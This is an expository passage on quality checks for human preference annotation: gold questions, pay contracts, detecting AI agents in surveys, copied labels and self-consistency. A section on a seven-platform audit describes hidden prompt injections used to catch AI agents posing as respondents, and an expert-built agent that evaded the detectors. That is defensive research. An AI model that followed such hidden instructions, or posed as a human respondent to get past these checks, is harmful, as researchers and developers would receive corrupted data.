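Audio engineers have used planted items in this way for years. *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (International Telecommunication Union, 2015) sets out the rules for one common listening test, ITU-R BS.1534. Listeners hear an original recording, labelled as the reference, and score several processed versions of it from 0 to 100. They also score, without labels, an exact copy of the original and two "anchors", versions that the laboratory has deliberately degraded. One anchor keeps only frequencies below 3.5 kHz, about the range of an old telephone line, and the other keeps those below 7 kHz.

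The hidden copy tests whether listeners report damage that is not there, and the anchors whether they miss damage that is. Under the standard, a laboratory should exclude a listener who does either of the following on more than 15 percent of the test items:

- scores the hidden copy below 90
- scores the 7 kHz anchor above 90

In a test with 20 items, a listener could make three such mistakes of either type and would be excluded after a fourth. The anchor rule has an exception for any item on which more than a quarter of listeners score the anchor above 90. The filter may have made little audible difference to that recording, so the laboratory should not exclude anyone for scoring it that high. Few annotation projects describe a similar safeguard, but they could easily adopt one. When many otherwise reliable annotators fail the same gold question, the developer should suspect the question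 first.

The ITU is more cautious about listeners who differ from the rest. If a score lies far outside the range of the others, the laboratory should look for a cause, perhaps by asking the listener whether the score reflected a real opinion. It should remove the score only if it was an error. A companion report, ITU (2014), measures listeners on discrimination (whether they can tell versions apart), reliability (whether they repeat their scores) and agreement with others. For this test, a laboratory can exclude listeners who fall below the threshold on both discrimination and reliability. Agreement is not part of that rule, so a listener with unusual but stable taste can stay.

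Hidden references are harder to use with text. In the listening test, the right score for the hidden copy is certain because listeners judge how far each version departs from the original, and the copy is identical to it. There is no equally certain score for a human translation. Kim and colleagues found that professional-style error annotation at WMT ranked the human translation above the machine ones in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. Annotators found errors in 19 to 87 percent of the human-translated segments, depending on the language pair.

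A developer who planted those translations and expected them to win would therefore have penalised annotators for noticing real errors. Planting an expert's answer to a medical or legal question carries the same risk now that models sometimes write better ones. Planting an exact copy of the reference text is safer. In the crowd-sourced translation method, workers judging meaning sometimes saw a human translation above an identical text, and the researchers caught many cheats because they gave the identical text a low score.

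### Timing limits and written reasons

Developers can also check whether annotators are careful without planting items, by measuring how long they take. Pearmut shows organisers these times alongside how often annotators pass attention checks. A minimum time identifies people who could not have read the material, such as the crowd worker mentioned above who rated summaries faster than anyone could read the articles, but not people who leave an item open for a while and then guess.

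A minimum annotation time is hard to set for experts. Two typical MedArena answers total about 8,200 characters, or roughly 1,400 words, which take five or six minutes to read at 250 words a minute. But a clinician who finds a dangerous dose in one answer's first paragraph can reasonably decide sooner. A short time is therefore a reason to check an annotator's work, but poor grounds for rejecting a label automatically.

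Reviewers can check annotators' work by reading the reasons they give for their choices. Meta required written reasons for every choice in the training phase of Community Alignment and for 28 percent of annotations afterwards. Trained auditors graded a random sample from more than 1,000 training conversations, and a queue could continue only once 85 percent of its reasons were graded medium or high. In the main phase, the researchers removed annotators who repeatedly gave poor reasons, pasted in text or appeared to use AI to write their responses.

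An annotator's written reason can reveal a misreading that the choice alone would hide, such as praise for a source that the answer never cites. But annotators had to write their reasons in English, even when judging Italian or Hindi, so that managers could read them. A low grade might therefore reflect weak English. Auditors who lack an expert's training also can't tell a sound technical reason from one that is only plausible, and people can write convincing justifications for choices they did not make.

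### Pay that depends on gold questions

In the checks described so far, the penalty for failing is removal. Two 2025 papers with several authors in common, Liu and colleagues' and *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, treat annotation as a contract, in what economists call a principal–agent problem. The company cannot see how much effort an annotator makes, so it announces a payment rule designed on the expectation that the annotator will choose the level of effort that pays best.

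Under a "binary" contract, annotators receive a base wage plus a bonus W if they do well enough on n gold questions. In a simplified version of the researchers' example, each gold question yields a noisy score whose average equals the annotator's effort θ and whose standard deviation is 1. The company pays the bonus if the mean score is at least τ, and each unit of effort costs the annotator c. The annotator's expected gain, leaving aside the base wage, is

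$$W\,\Phi\big(\sqrt{n}\,(\theta-\tau)\big) - c\,\theta$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the first term is the bonus times the chance of earning it. The annotator raises effort until a little more would cost as much as it adds to the expected bonus. That happens at

$$\theta - \tau = \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\,\ln\frac{W\sqrt{n}}{c\sqrt{2\pi}}}$$

The left side is the safety margin, the amount by which effort exceeds the pass mark. Suppose the bonus is worth five units of effort. With 25 gold questions, the annotator keeps a margin of 0.43 and misses the bonus 1.6 percent of the time. With 100, the score is more predictable, so the annotator cuts the margin to 0.24 and misses the bonus 0.7 percent of the time. If effort had stayed the same, the extra questions would have cut the chance of a miss to about 1 in 100,000.

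Annotators therefore offset much of the benefit of better monitoring by working closer to the pass mark. The company can raise the mark, but annotators still run some risk of an unlucky failure, and the company has to compensate them for it. The researchers prove that the company's loss, compared with what it could achieve if it observed effort directly, shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold questions. Going from 100 gold questions to 400 reduces the loss by a little over half. Under a "linear" contract, which pays in proportion to average performance, the loss shrinks as 1/n, so the same increase would reduce it by three-quarters. Liu and colleagues prove that no contract can make the loss shrink at a faster rate than this. According to the golden-questions paper, the binary contract still has an advantage, because a pass mark gives the company clearer control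 over how hard people work.

In these models, label quality depends only on effort. That may be true of many crowd workers, but an oncologist who reads every word can still give a bad label after failing to keep up with a new treatment, and no bonus on gold questions would correct that.

### Gold questions chosen by a reward model

The contract theory requires gold questions to have near-certain answers and to look like the rest of the work. If opinion on a question is evenly split, the company cannot tell whether an annotator thought about it or guessed. Annotators who can recognise the gold questions will put effort only into those. The golden-questions paper recommends using between a few tens and a hundred, since annotators can more easily game a small set.

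To find them cheaply, the researchers run a reward model over the unlabelled pairs and calculate

$$c = 2\,\big|\hat p - \tfrac12\big|$$

where p̂ is the model's estimated probability that people prefer the first response. An estimate of 50 percent gives a certainty of 0, and one of 95 percent gives 0.9. The pairs with the highest certainty become the gold questions. On most of six preference datasets, the reward model matched the recorded preference more than 90 percent of the time among the tenth of pairs on which it was most certain. The paper describes all six as human preference data, but GPT-4 supplied the ratings for one of them, UltraFeedback, so agreement there is only agreement between two models.

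The researchers then compared disguised gold questions with announced ones on Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants. Ninety people each chose the safer response in nine pairs, two of which were checks. For half the participants, the checks were ordinary pairs on which a reward model's confidence was above 99.99 percent. The other half saw the same two pairs, each with an added sentence that identified it as an attention check and specified which response to select. Everyone could earn a bonus worth half the base pay by getting both checks right.

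| Type of check | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, both checks right | Accuracy, at least one check wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Announced | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The researchers conclude that disguised questions are better at identifying good annotators. The direction of the effect is plausible, but the evidence is weak. With seven questions each, a typical participant's score would vary by about 11 points through chance alone. The two gaps differ by 4 points, and the standard error of that difference would be about 5 even if half of each group had failed a check, which would give the most precise comparison. The experiment also doesn't test whether the bonus made people work harder, because everyone could earn it.

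Another problem is that the researchers measured accuracy only on ordinary pairs for which a reward model gave a probability above 90 percent to the response people had preferred. Scoring well therefore meant agreeing with earlier annotators on pairs where the model also agreed with them. The results don't show how either type of check relates to judgement on harder pairs.

Choosing gold questions by a model's certainty rewards annotators for agreeing with the model. This is harmless when the answer is obvious, as it is when one of two responses explains how to hurt someone, but harmful when the model is certain for a bad reason. The HelpSteer3 reward model described earlier was much less accurate when the wrong answer was the wordier one. If a model with that weakness picked the gold questions, some answer keys would wrongly favor the longer response, and annotators would lose money for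 choosing the better one. Developers might then train the next reward model on these annotators' labels and give it the same weakness.

Wrong answer keys hurt experts most, because developers hire them to find errors that models miss. Suppose 5 percent of the keys are wrong and an expert answers all 50 gold questions correctly. If the bonus requires a perfect match with the key, as it did on Prolific, the expert has an 8 percent chance of earning it. Allowing up to five mismatches raises the chance to 96 percent. The paper suggests having human experts review the model's selection. This would help most if they answered the questions before seeing the model's choice and the developer dropped any pair they disputed.

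### Why disputed items cannot serve as checks

Dropping disputed pairs keeps the test fair, but it also limits what the test can measure. Take again the annotator who guesses on 20 percent of items, and suppose that a share p of careful experts prefer response A. A careful expert picked at random chooses A with probability p, and the partial guesser does so with probability 0.8p + 0.1. The difference between them is

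$$p - (0.8p + 0.1) = 0.2\,(p - 0.5)$$

When every expert prefers A, the guesser chooses A 10 percentage points less often than an expert does, and a few dozen items are usually enough to detect the difference. When 60 percent of experts prefer A, the difference falls to 2 points, and a developer would need thousands of items to detect it reliably. When experts are evenly split, there is no difference, and the guesser's labels can't be told apart from an expert's.

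If a developer sets an answer key for a disputed item, the item will only select annotators who share the developer's preference, as it would in a qualification test. A lawyer who spots every invented citation among the planted items has shown that she reads closely and knows that citations must be real, but those items don't test how she chooses between two accurate briefs when one is cautious and the other bold.

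## Checking that a human expert gave the answer

Getting a run of planted items right no longer makes it almost certain that an annotator read them, because an AI can now answer them. Until recently, the only way to pass without reading them was to guess well. Westwood (2025) showed this change in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, using an AI respondent built on o4-mini, an OpenAI model, and given a new invented identity for each run through a set of survey questions. It passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks.

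The careful annotator in the previous section passes three checks in a row 94 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for someone guessing at random on two-option checks and 99.4 percent for an agent as good as Westwood's. Passing is still strong evidence against guessing, but it's no evidence against an agent, and a stricter pass mark would exclude careful people before agents. Anders, Buder and colleagues (2026) point out in *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* that researchers designed these checks to catch inattention and misunderstanding.

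Westwood showed what an agent could do but did not measure how many are answering surveys. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that Westwood never tested whether an agent could stay in a live panel, where companies verify identities and monitor each account's history. One of them works for the recruitment website Prolific, whose own study found little AI contamination but used participants with high approval ratings. Westwood told Retraction Watch (*Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, 2026) that outsiders could not verify the result because Prolific had not given them access to its authenticity checker.

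### The seven-platform audit

In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) first had research assistants give a survey containing 12 tests for AI to 211 people in person, so they knew these respondents were human. They then ran the survey on seven online platforms, with a total of 893 respondents, and had AI agents complete it too. The agents included three commercial products (ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity Comet and Manus) and several that the researchers or outside experts had built or customised for the study.

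A test counted as effective if fewer than 2 percent of the verified people failed it and more than 40 percent of the commercial agents did. Five qualified:

- a measure of typing patterns
- a "reverse shibboleth", a question meant to draw out abilities that people lack
- two prompt injections, which are instructions that software can read but people can't see, one asking for a particular choice and the other for particular text
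- reCAPTCHA v3, Google's background check for automated visitors

The researchers flagged anyone who failed at least one of the five. This caught every commercial agent working from simple instructions.

| Group | Respondents | Failed the typing test | Failed any of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified people, in person | 211 | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 3.8% | 8.6% |
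| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| CloudResearch's MTurk sample | 100 | 37.0% | 41.0% |

MTurk is Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Prolific's failure rate was not statistically distinguishable from that of the verified people.

Without the in-person group, the researchers could have badly misread their own tests. On some of the seven tests they rejected, more than 16 percent of verified people failed. A researcher who relied on one of those tests would have reported that about one respondent in six was a machine, even on a panel with no AI agents. Other rejected tests were useless because almost all the people and almost all the agents passed.

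The baseline also helps to interpret a failure. Suppose a share a of respondents are agents, all agents fail, and real people fail 2.4 percent of the time. The overall failure rate f is then

$$f = a + 0.024\,(1-a), \qquad\text{so}\qquad a = \frac{f-0.024}{0.976}$$

By this calculation, about 40 percent of the MTurk sample and 4 percent of the Prolific sample were agents. About one in 28 of the participants flagged on MTurk would be human, compared with nearly four in ten on Prolific. A failed test is therefore good grounds for excluding a participant on MTurk but poor grounds on Prolific. Real people may also fail more often at home than under supervision, because they can look up answers and paste text.

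There were enough flagged responses to change a result. The survey asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. The MTurk sample's average rating was 2.33, compared with 0.86 for the verified in-person group. After the researchers removed the flagged responses, the MTurk average fell to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person group's.

### From survey panels to expert pools

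The audit covered survey platforms, so its rates can't be applied to pools of vetted doctors or lawyers. The false-positive rate may not apply either. A question that almost nobody can answer is a reasonable trap for a general panel, but developers hire experts to answer such questions. A test for an expert pool needs its own baseline, measured on specialists who were observed while taking it.

The expense of running an AI agent is also much weaker protection at professional rates than in surveys. One expert who knew all the tests in advance built an agent that the researchers never detected, although the expert did not attempt the reCAPTCHA test. Each run cost $6.23 and took 22.5 minutes, in a survey that paid $1 and took people about eight minutes. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues reasonably conclude that nobody would make money this way from surveys. But the agent cost about $17 an hour to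 run, while the advertisement that led one writer to the data company Mercor offered at least $45 an hour, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese report on people who train AI. A developer paying such rates would depend more on keeping its tests secret and changing them, as the researchers advise.

The tests were also not designed to detect a person who asks a chatbot for its opinion before answering, and the researchers acknowledge that the tests may miss this. When a person helped the Atlas agent through the survey, the tests flagged 67 percent of runs instead of 100 percent, though a flaw in the survey's design may explain part of the drop.

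*Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of help "partial mediation" and describes a continuum between it and "full delegation", where an agent does everything. Partial mediation is probably far more common. Westwood cites a 2024 survey in which 34.3 percent of a Prolific sample reported using AI to answer open-ended questions. That is nearly six times the failure rate in the later audit of the same platform, but both figures can be right because they measure different behaviour.

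### What is known about paid annotators

Direct evidence about experts who label data for AI developers is thin. Most of it is journalism, and none of it gives a rate.

The most detailed account is *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), which draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors working on OpenAI projects. Two of the contractors said people had lost their jobs for using AI. One claimed that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands, and another admitted using it and shared what appeared to be a termination letter. Mercor, which employed two of the three, told Cox that its contracts ban language models and that it removes anyone it confirms has used one.

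*Njerëzit e punësuar për të stërvitur AI pranojnë se po përdorin AI* (Benja, 2026), an Albanian summary of a *New Scientist* investigation, similarly reports that many people paid to train leading models use chatbots for the work, against company rules. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises leaked documents about an earlier case, "Bulba Experts", a programme explicitly for experts that the labelling company Scale AI ran for Google. According to the documents, contributors submitted gibberish and "GPT-generated thought processes" between March 2023 and April 2024. Scale AI called the story inaccurate and said it had removed spam before customers received anything.

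These accounts establish that the practice exists and that companies take it seriously. They don't show what share of expert labels is affected, because the number of dismissals depends on how hard a company looks as well as on how many people break the rule. Studies of crowd workers offer a rough comparison. Rilla and colleagues cite an experiment in which up to 24 percent of workers used a language model after researchers had asked them not to. In their own pilot on Prolific, 45 percent of participants copied or pasted on a page with an open-ended question, though people also do this for other reasons. Both figures come from writing tasks. An annotator who only has to pick one of two answers would save less typing by using a model, but may still use one to avoid the reading.

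Reviewers have little evidence to rely on when they suspect an annotator of using AI. According to one document that Cox obtained, they should not use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable, and should instead judge the overall pattern of someone's work. They look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and very fast completion. A careful expert who writes formally could easily arouse suspicion, and a preference label on its own contains no prose to examine.

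### Why a credential check does not settle it

A credential check establishes who holds an account, but not whether that person formed the judgements later recorded under it. Mercor required one writer it recruited to sign a contract, undergo a background check and install monitoring software. Even with these checks, which are stricter than most of the screening described earlier, Mercor still finds people using AI.

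An annotator's identity may also be wrong. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that the psychologist Leib Litman investigated MTurk responses that looked like the work of bots and found that they came from real people in other countries, many with little English. He also found people buying and selling MTurk worker IDs. All of these respondents could truthfully have said they were human. A genuine, correctly identified annotator can also give worthless labels without using AI. Another contractor told Cox about choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst output.

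A developer pays an oncologist for what a chatbot lacks, above all the ability to notice when the chatbot is wrong. If the oncologist copies a chatbot's answer, the developer gets none of that expertise, even when the answer is right, and could have got the same label directly for almost nothing. The loss is greater with questions of taste or value, because the label is supposed to record what the expert thinks. For questions with a checkable answer, a developer could sensibly permit chatbot use and ask annotators to disclose it. An oncologist who uses a chatbot to look up a drug interaction and then checks the source may well produce a better label than one who relies on memory.

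### How AI help can raise agreement

Copied labels are hard to detect with the usual statistics because they make the data look better. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* with 410 crowd workers. In the main experiment, the workers read 200 excerpts from community conversations about health and vaccines and marked which themes each contained. Some worked unaided, and others saw labels GPT-4 had suggested.

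Without suggestions, a majority of the five people reading an excerpt chose 40 percent of the labels that GPT-4 would have proposed. With suggestions, a majority chose between 81 and 87 percent. All five chose GPT-4's label 8 percent of the time when unaided and 38 percent of the time when the interface had already highlighted it. The content of the data also changed. Majorities found people "basing decisions on data" in 4 excerpts without GPT-4's suggestions and in 19 with them.

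The usual warning signs did not appear. Workers failed 11.6 percent of the comprehension questions, with no significant difference between those who had suggestions and those who did not. They didn't work faster with suggestions, and in most conditions they felt more confident. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that experts may be harder to sway. People who seek out a chatbot's opinion may also treat it differently from one they didn't ask for.

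A simple calculation shows what the same effect could do to an expert panel. Suppose that on close comparisons any two experts agree 65 percent of the time, and each agrees with a popular chatbot 65 percent of the time. Now let each expert copy the chatbot on a random half of the items. Two experts will both have copied on a quarter of the items, where they always agree, and on the rest they agree 65 percent of the time as before:

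$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.65 = 0.74$$

Only a quarter of these comparisons now compare two experts' own judgements, so the nine-point rise in agreement is not good evidence that the guidelines have improved. If the developer takes the majority vote of three such experts, at least two of them will have copied from the chatbot on half of the items, and the chatbot's answers will determine those results.

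The chatbot will also look like a better judge than it is, because it now matches 83 percent of the experts' labels instead of 65 percent. Schroeder and colleagues found a similar distortion when they graded GPT-4 against the workers' majority labels. GPT-4's F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions.

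### Looking for what experts add

Since a preference label has no writing style to analyse, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, look instead for information that annotators share with one another but not with a model. The developer first has a language model label the items. It then takes the items on which the model gave the same answer, k, and compares how often an annotator i matches a colleague j on the same item, q, with how often i's answer to q matches j's answer to a different item, q′. For a choice between two responses, the score is in effect

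$$s_i=\sum_k P(Z=k)\,\Big[P(X_{i,q}=X_{j,q}\mid k)-P(X_{i,q}=X_{j,q'}\mid k)\Big]$$

where Z is the model's label and X an annotator's.

For example, two careful experts might review 100 pairs on which the model preferred response 1 and each overrule it on 20, including 15 that they both overrule. They would agree on 90 percent of the pairs, but if the developer compared one expert's answers with the other's answers to different pairs, they would agree only 68 percent of the time. The score is the difference, 0.22. Someone who copied the model would choose response 1 every time and match a careful expert 80 percent of the time whether or not the pairs were the same, so their score would be zero.

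The researchers tested their assumptions on two sets of subjective labels with five language models. They then simulated annotators who cheat, and in mixed crowds their method was the most robust of those they compared. It can expose people who copy all their answers from a model, or who copy some and judge the rest honestly, but it can't reliably expose people who blend their own view with the model's on each item. The researchers say catching every such strategy may require a substantial number of verified answers. The method works best when the developer has sampled the same model that the annotators used.

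A low score does not prove that an expert copied the model's answers. An expert who reads every word and honestly agrees with the model each time also scores zero. An expert who overrules the model on 20 pairs, for good reasons that no colleague has spotted, can score below zero. If a colleague overrules the model on 20 other pairs, the two experts agree on 60 percent of the pairs, compared with 68 percent when the developer compares their answers to different pairs, so the score is −0.08. On a panel of rare specialists, the developer may most need to keep the expert with the lowest score.

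Watching experts work is a more direct check. Rilla and colleagues consider live supervised sessions, for example over a video call, the strongest form of verification, though an expensive one. A developer could supervise a small random share of each expert's comparisons and check whether the expert agrees with popular chatbots more often when working alone. If each comparison takes over an hour, supervising even 20 per expert would take more than 20 hours of someone else's time.

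## How often experts contradict their own earlier judgements, and why

An oncologist who prefers one of two answers today might not prefer it next week. If her preference would change, her label partly reflects when she gave it, and a reward model will learn from that as well as from her expertise. Developers can measure annotators' self-consistency by showing them some items a second time.

### The repeat test

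The developer takes a sample of items that an annotator has already judged, mixes them unmarked into later work and compares the two sets of answers. The sample should be random, because almost everyone will look consistent on clear-cut items alone, and even a careful expert may look erratic if all the repeats are close calls.

Measuring self-consistency requires a fairly large sample of repeated ratings. In *CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025), six physicians rated answers to patients' questions for correctness, relevance and how well they communicated risks. At the end of the study, each physician rated six of the first answers again. The researchers found this sample too small for firm conclusions. A physician whose true self-consistency is 80 percent would repeat all six ratings 26 percent of the time, and four or fewer 34 percent of the time. Fifty repeats would cut the standard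 error from 16 percentage points to 6. But the physicians took about four minutes to rate a whole answer, so fifty repeats would take each of them more than three hours.

Annotators who remember their first answers will look more consistent than they are. Suppose an annotator remembers a share m of her answers and repeats them, and would make the same choice on a share s of the other items. Her measured self-consistency is then

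$$m + (1-m)\,s$$

Annotators who remember their earlier answers can appear more consistent than they are. If an annotator would give the same answer 68 percent of the time without remembering her first one, but remembers and repeats three answers in ten, she will agree with herself on about 78 percent of items. A longer wait between rounds reduces this effect, but it also gives her time to learn something new or adopt a different standard. Researchers can partly address the problem by asking annotators to flag any item they recognise and analysing those items separately.

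The result also depends on what counts as the same answer. A physician who moves from "agree" to "partially agree" has changed her rating on a five-point scale. Bologna and colleagues merged those two options before calculating agreement, because they thought the finer distinction added variability without adding value.

Repeating a comparison in the same order can't reveal a habit of choosing whichever output is on the left. If an annotator does this on 20 percent of pairs and judges the rest consistently, she will match her earlier choices 100 percent of the time when the order stays the same and 80 percent when the developer reverses it. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were, then rated some pairs again after a substantial delay and in reverse order. They gave exactly the same rating for overall similarity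 in 16 of 24 cases, and the average change was a third of a point on a five-point scale. The same annotators gave the top score in 46 of 48 checks that used identical responses, so they were evidently reading the responses, even though they changed a third of their ratings for overall similarity.

Researchers can also test whether people contradict themselves by changing the format of the question. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, asked 33 people on a graduate computer science course to score responses from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, to choose between the same responses in pairs. The preference implied by a person's scores matched their direct choice 60 percent of the time, about as often as two different people's direct choices on the same pair matched each other (59 percent).

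Many of these mismatches were mild. Someone who scores both responses 4 may still slightly prefer one of them, and under the strict count that is a contradiction. If a tie counts as compatible with either preference, the students' two sets of answers matched on 88 percent of pairs and were reversed on the other 12 percent.

### Circular preferences

A developer can also find contradictions by looking for circular preferences, which doesn't require repeating a comparison. The lawyer mentioned earlier, for example, preferred memo A to B, B to C and C to A. Statisticians call this a circular triad. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) cites two papers on counting these triads, along with a 1940 paper on paired comparisons by M. G. Kendall and B. Babington Smith.

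*Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) gives a condition that also covers the strength of preferences. Let ν be the margin by which the first output beats the second, with a negative number if it loses. The three margins are consistent if

$$\nu_{AB} + \nu_{BC} + \nu_{CA} = 0$$

Suppose a lawyer says that memo A beats B by 2 points, B beats C by 1, and A and C are equal. The first two margins imply that A beats C by 3, so her judgements conflict even though she never preferred C to A. The method splits her margins into a part that fits a ranking and a circular part. Here, in the circular part, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by one point. Removing it leaves A one point better than both B and C, which tie.

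Some circles arise by chance. If an annotator has a true ranking and each of her choices follows it with probability p, the chance of a circle among three outputs is

$$p^2(1-p) + p(1-p)^2 = p(1-p)$$

An annotator who follows her ranking 80 percent of the time will, by chance, judge 16 percent of triads in a circle, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Someone tossing a coin will do so in 25 percent. A developer should therefore repeat all three comparisons before concluding that a circle is more than chance. The 80 percent annotator would produce the same circle twice by chance in only about 2 percent of triads.

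An expert whose preferences repeatedly form a circle may have more than one sensible ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) examines this possibility in AI models, but the same logic applies to people. A lawyer might rank three memos A, B, C when she is thinking about accuracy and B, C, A when she is thinking about brevity. If she thinks about accuracy when comparing A with B, and brevity when comparing C with A, she will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, even though each choice follows a coherent ranking.

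### Ten people, three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a repeat test of ordinary preference labels, collected to find out whether people like chatbots to use personal information about them. Participants recruited through Prolific supplied questions from their own ChatGPT histories, then compared pairs of answers, one of which a model had written with access to personal details. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices.

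The experts preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 cases (68 percent). When they had first called an answer "much better", they preferred it again in 34 of 46 cases (74 percent), compared with 17 of 29 (59 percent) when they had called it "slightly better".

These were general users, so the result doesn't measure the consistency of doctors or lawyers. But they were judging answers to their own questions, so they were best placed to say which answer they wanted. The researchers had also selected pairs with substantial differences, which should have made the choices easier to repeat. However, each of the 75 first judgements favoured one answer over the other, and the scale included "about the same", so some of the 24 changes may have been moves to the middle rather than reversals. The sample is also small enough that, even if all 75 comparisons were independent, the true rate of unchanged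 judgements could plausibly lie anywhere from 57 to 79 percent.

### Two explanations for 68 percent

Suppose that every comparison is a choice between two answers, and that a person makes their usual choice with probability p. They will choose the same answer twice with probability p² + (1 − p)². If p is 80 percent for every pair, that comes to

$$0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$$

But the same figure would result if people had completely stable preferences on 36 percent of pairs and tossed a coin on the other 64 percent:

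$$0.36 + 0.64 \times 0.5 = 0.68$$

The two cases have different consequences for a developer:

| | Usual choice 80% of the time on every pair | 36% stable, 64% coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer on two showings | 68% | 68% |
| Same answer on three showings | 52% | 52% |
| Two choices each way on four showings | 15% | 24% |
| Best possible accuracy when predicting one choice | 80% | 68% |

Showing each pair a third time would not help tell the cases apart, because the chance of two matching answers and the chance of three both depend only on the average of p(1 − p). A fourth showing would help, but the developer would need about 150 pairs, each judged four times, to detect the difference reliably.

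If an annotator makes their usual choice 80 percent of the time on every pair, asking them three times and taking the majority would recover that choice 90 percent of the time. If the annotator instead chooses at random on most pairs, repetition can only identify those pairs, since there is no usual choice to recover. The developer would do better to record them as ties.

The strength ratings suggest that some preferences are firmer than others, although the gap between 74 and 59 percent has a standard error of about 11 points and could be due to chance. The researchers acted on the difference anyway and tested their reward model only on strong preferences.

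Self-consistency also limits how well any model can predict the labels. With a self-consistency of s, the best possible accuracy lies between s and

$$\frac{1+\sqrt{2s-1}}{2}$$

The reward model predicted 72.8 percent of the strong preferences, which the researchers note is close to the 73.9 percent rate at which people agreed with themselves. By this formula, however, the ceiling could be anywhere from 74 to 85 percent, so the model could be anywhere from about 1 to 12 points below it.

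### Repeat tests of experts

There is less direct evidence about professionals, and one of the clearest studies concerns wine. In *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, Hodgson (2008) tested between 65 and 70 expert judges a year from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four received a flight of 30 wines that included three samples from the same bottle. Only about 10 percent of judges scored the identical samples within a single medal group. Another 10 percent sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold. Judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked.

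Memory probably inflated these results less than it would with text, because a judge can't see that two glasses came from the same bottle, while a reader can recognise a paragraph. Tasting also has its own sources of error, since one wine can affect how the next one tastes, so the figures can't be used to estimate how consistent lawyers or doctors are. They do show that experience and a place on a professional panel don't guarantee repeatable judgements. Hodgson (2009), in *How Expert are “Expert” Wine Judges?*, suggested using consistency to define an expert. Fewer than 30 percent of the judges in two studies would meet his proposed threshold.

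In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to the work that AI developers commission. Three researchers in language technology and six IT professionals, with an average of 6.4 years' experience, scored business proposals that AI systems had generated from patents. The six criteria were technical validity, innovativeness, specificity, whether the proposal met a real need, market size and competitive advantage.

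Lin and colleagues asked experts to rescore some proposals about three months after first scoring them. Of the repeated scores, 37.5 percent were unchanged, 25 percent were one point lower and 37.5 percent one point higher. The researchers conclude that expert judgement is unstable over time.

The number of scores the experts repeated is not reported. The percentages are exactly three-eighths, two-eighths and three-eighths, so there could have been as few as eight. If three of eight scores were unchanged, the true rate of unchanged scores could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 76 percent. No score moved by more than one point, which might matter little to a developer who only needed to separate strong proposals from weak ones. The changes could be serious for a developer who trained a model on the exact scores, or on a preference between two proposals one point apart.

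### Answers without a settled preference

Repeat tests measure how often annotators change their answers, but they don't explain why. A position paper by Ghafouri and colleagues draws on sixty years of research in psychology and political science to distinguish four things that an annotator's answer may represent. They applied these categories to PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses, by looking for cases where one person had rated the same response to the same prompt more than once. The table gives an example of each category, with one annotator's ratings on a scale up to 100.

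| Category | What lies behind the answer | Example | Ratings | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No real preference; the task requires an answer | A polite reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A judgement built from whatever comes to mind | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | A misreading or confusion about the task | A reply that merely repeated the user's words | 47, 1 | 4 |
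| Genuine preference | A real view, which may not be fully formed | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be good | 63, 85 | 1 |

The researchers chose these 44 cases because the ratings differed by at least 15 points, so the 57 percent classed as non-attitudes is a share of contradictions, not of all preference labels. They also give conflicting estimates of how common contradictions are. In their main analysis of PRISM, 19.9 percent of 683 pairs of ratings for similar prompts differed by at least 15 points. In a robustness check with the same similarity threshold, 54.9 percent of 43,933 pairs did.

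Sorting the cases required a good deal of interpretation. Ghafouri and colleagues classed all 18 contradictions about greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. They take this pattern as support for their categories, but it partly follows from their method, because they had already used the type of content to decide whether a stable preference was plausible. The context may also have differed. A person who thanks a chatbot and then rates its "you're welcome" may be rating the whole conversation.

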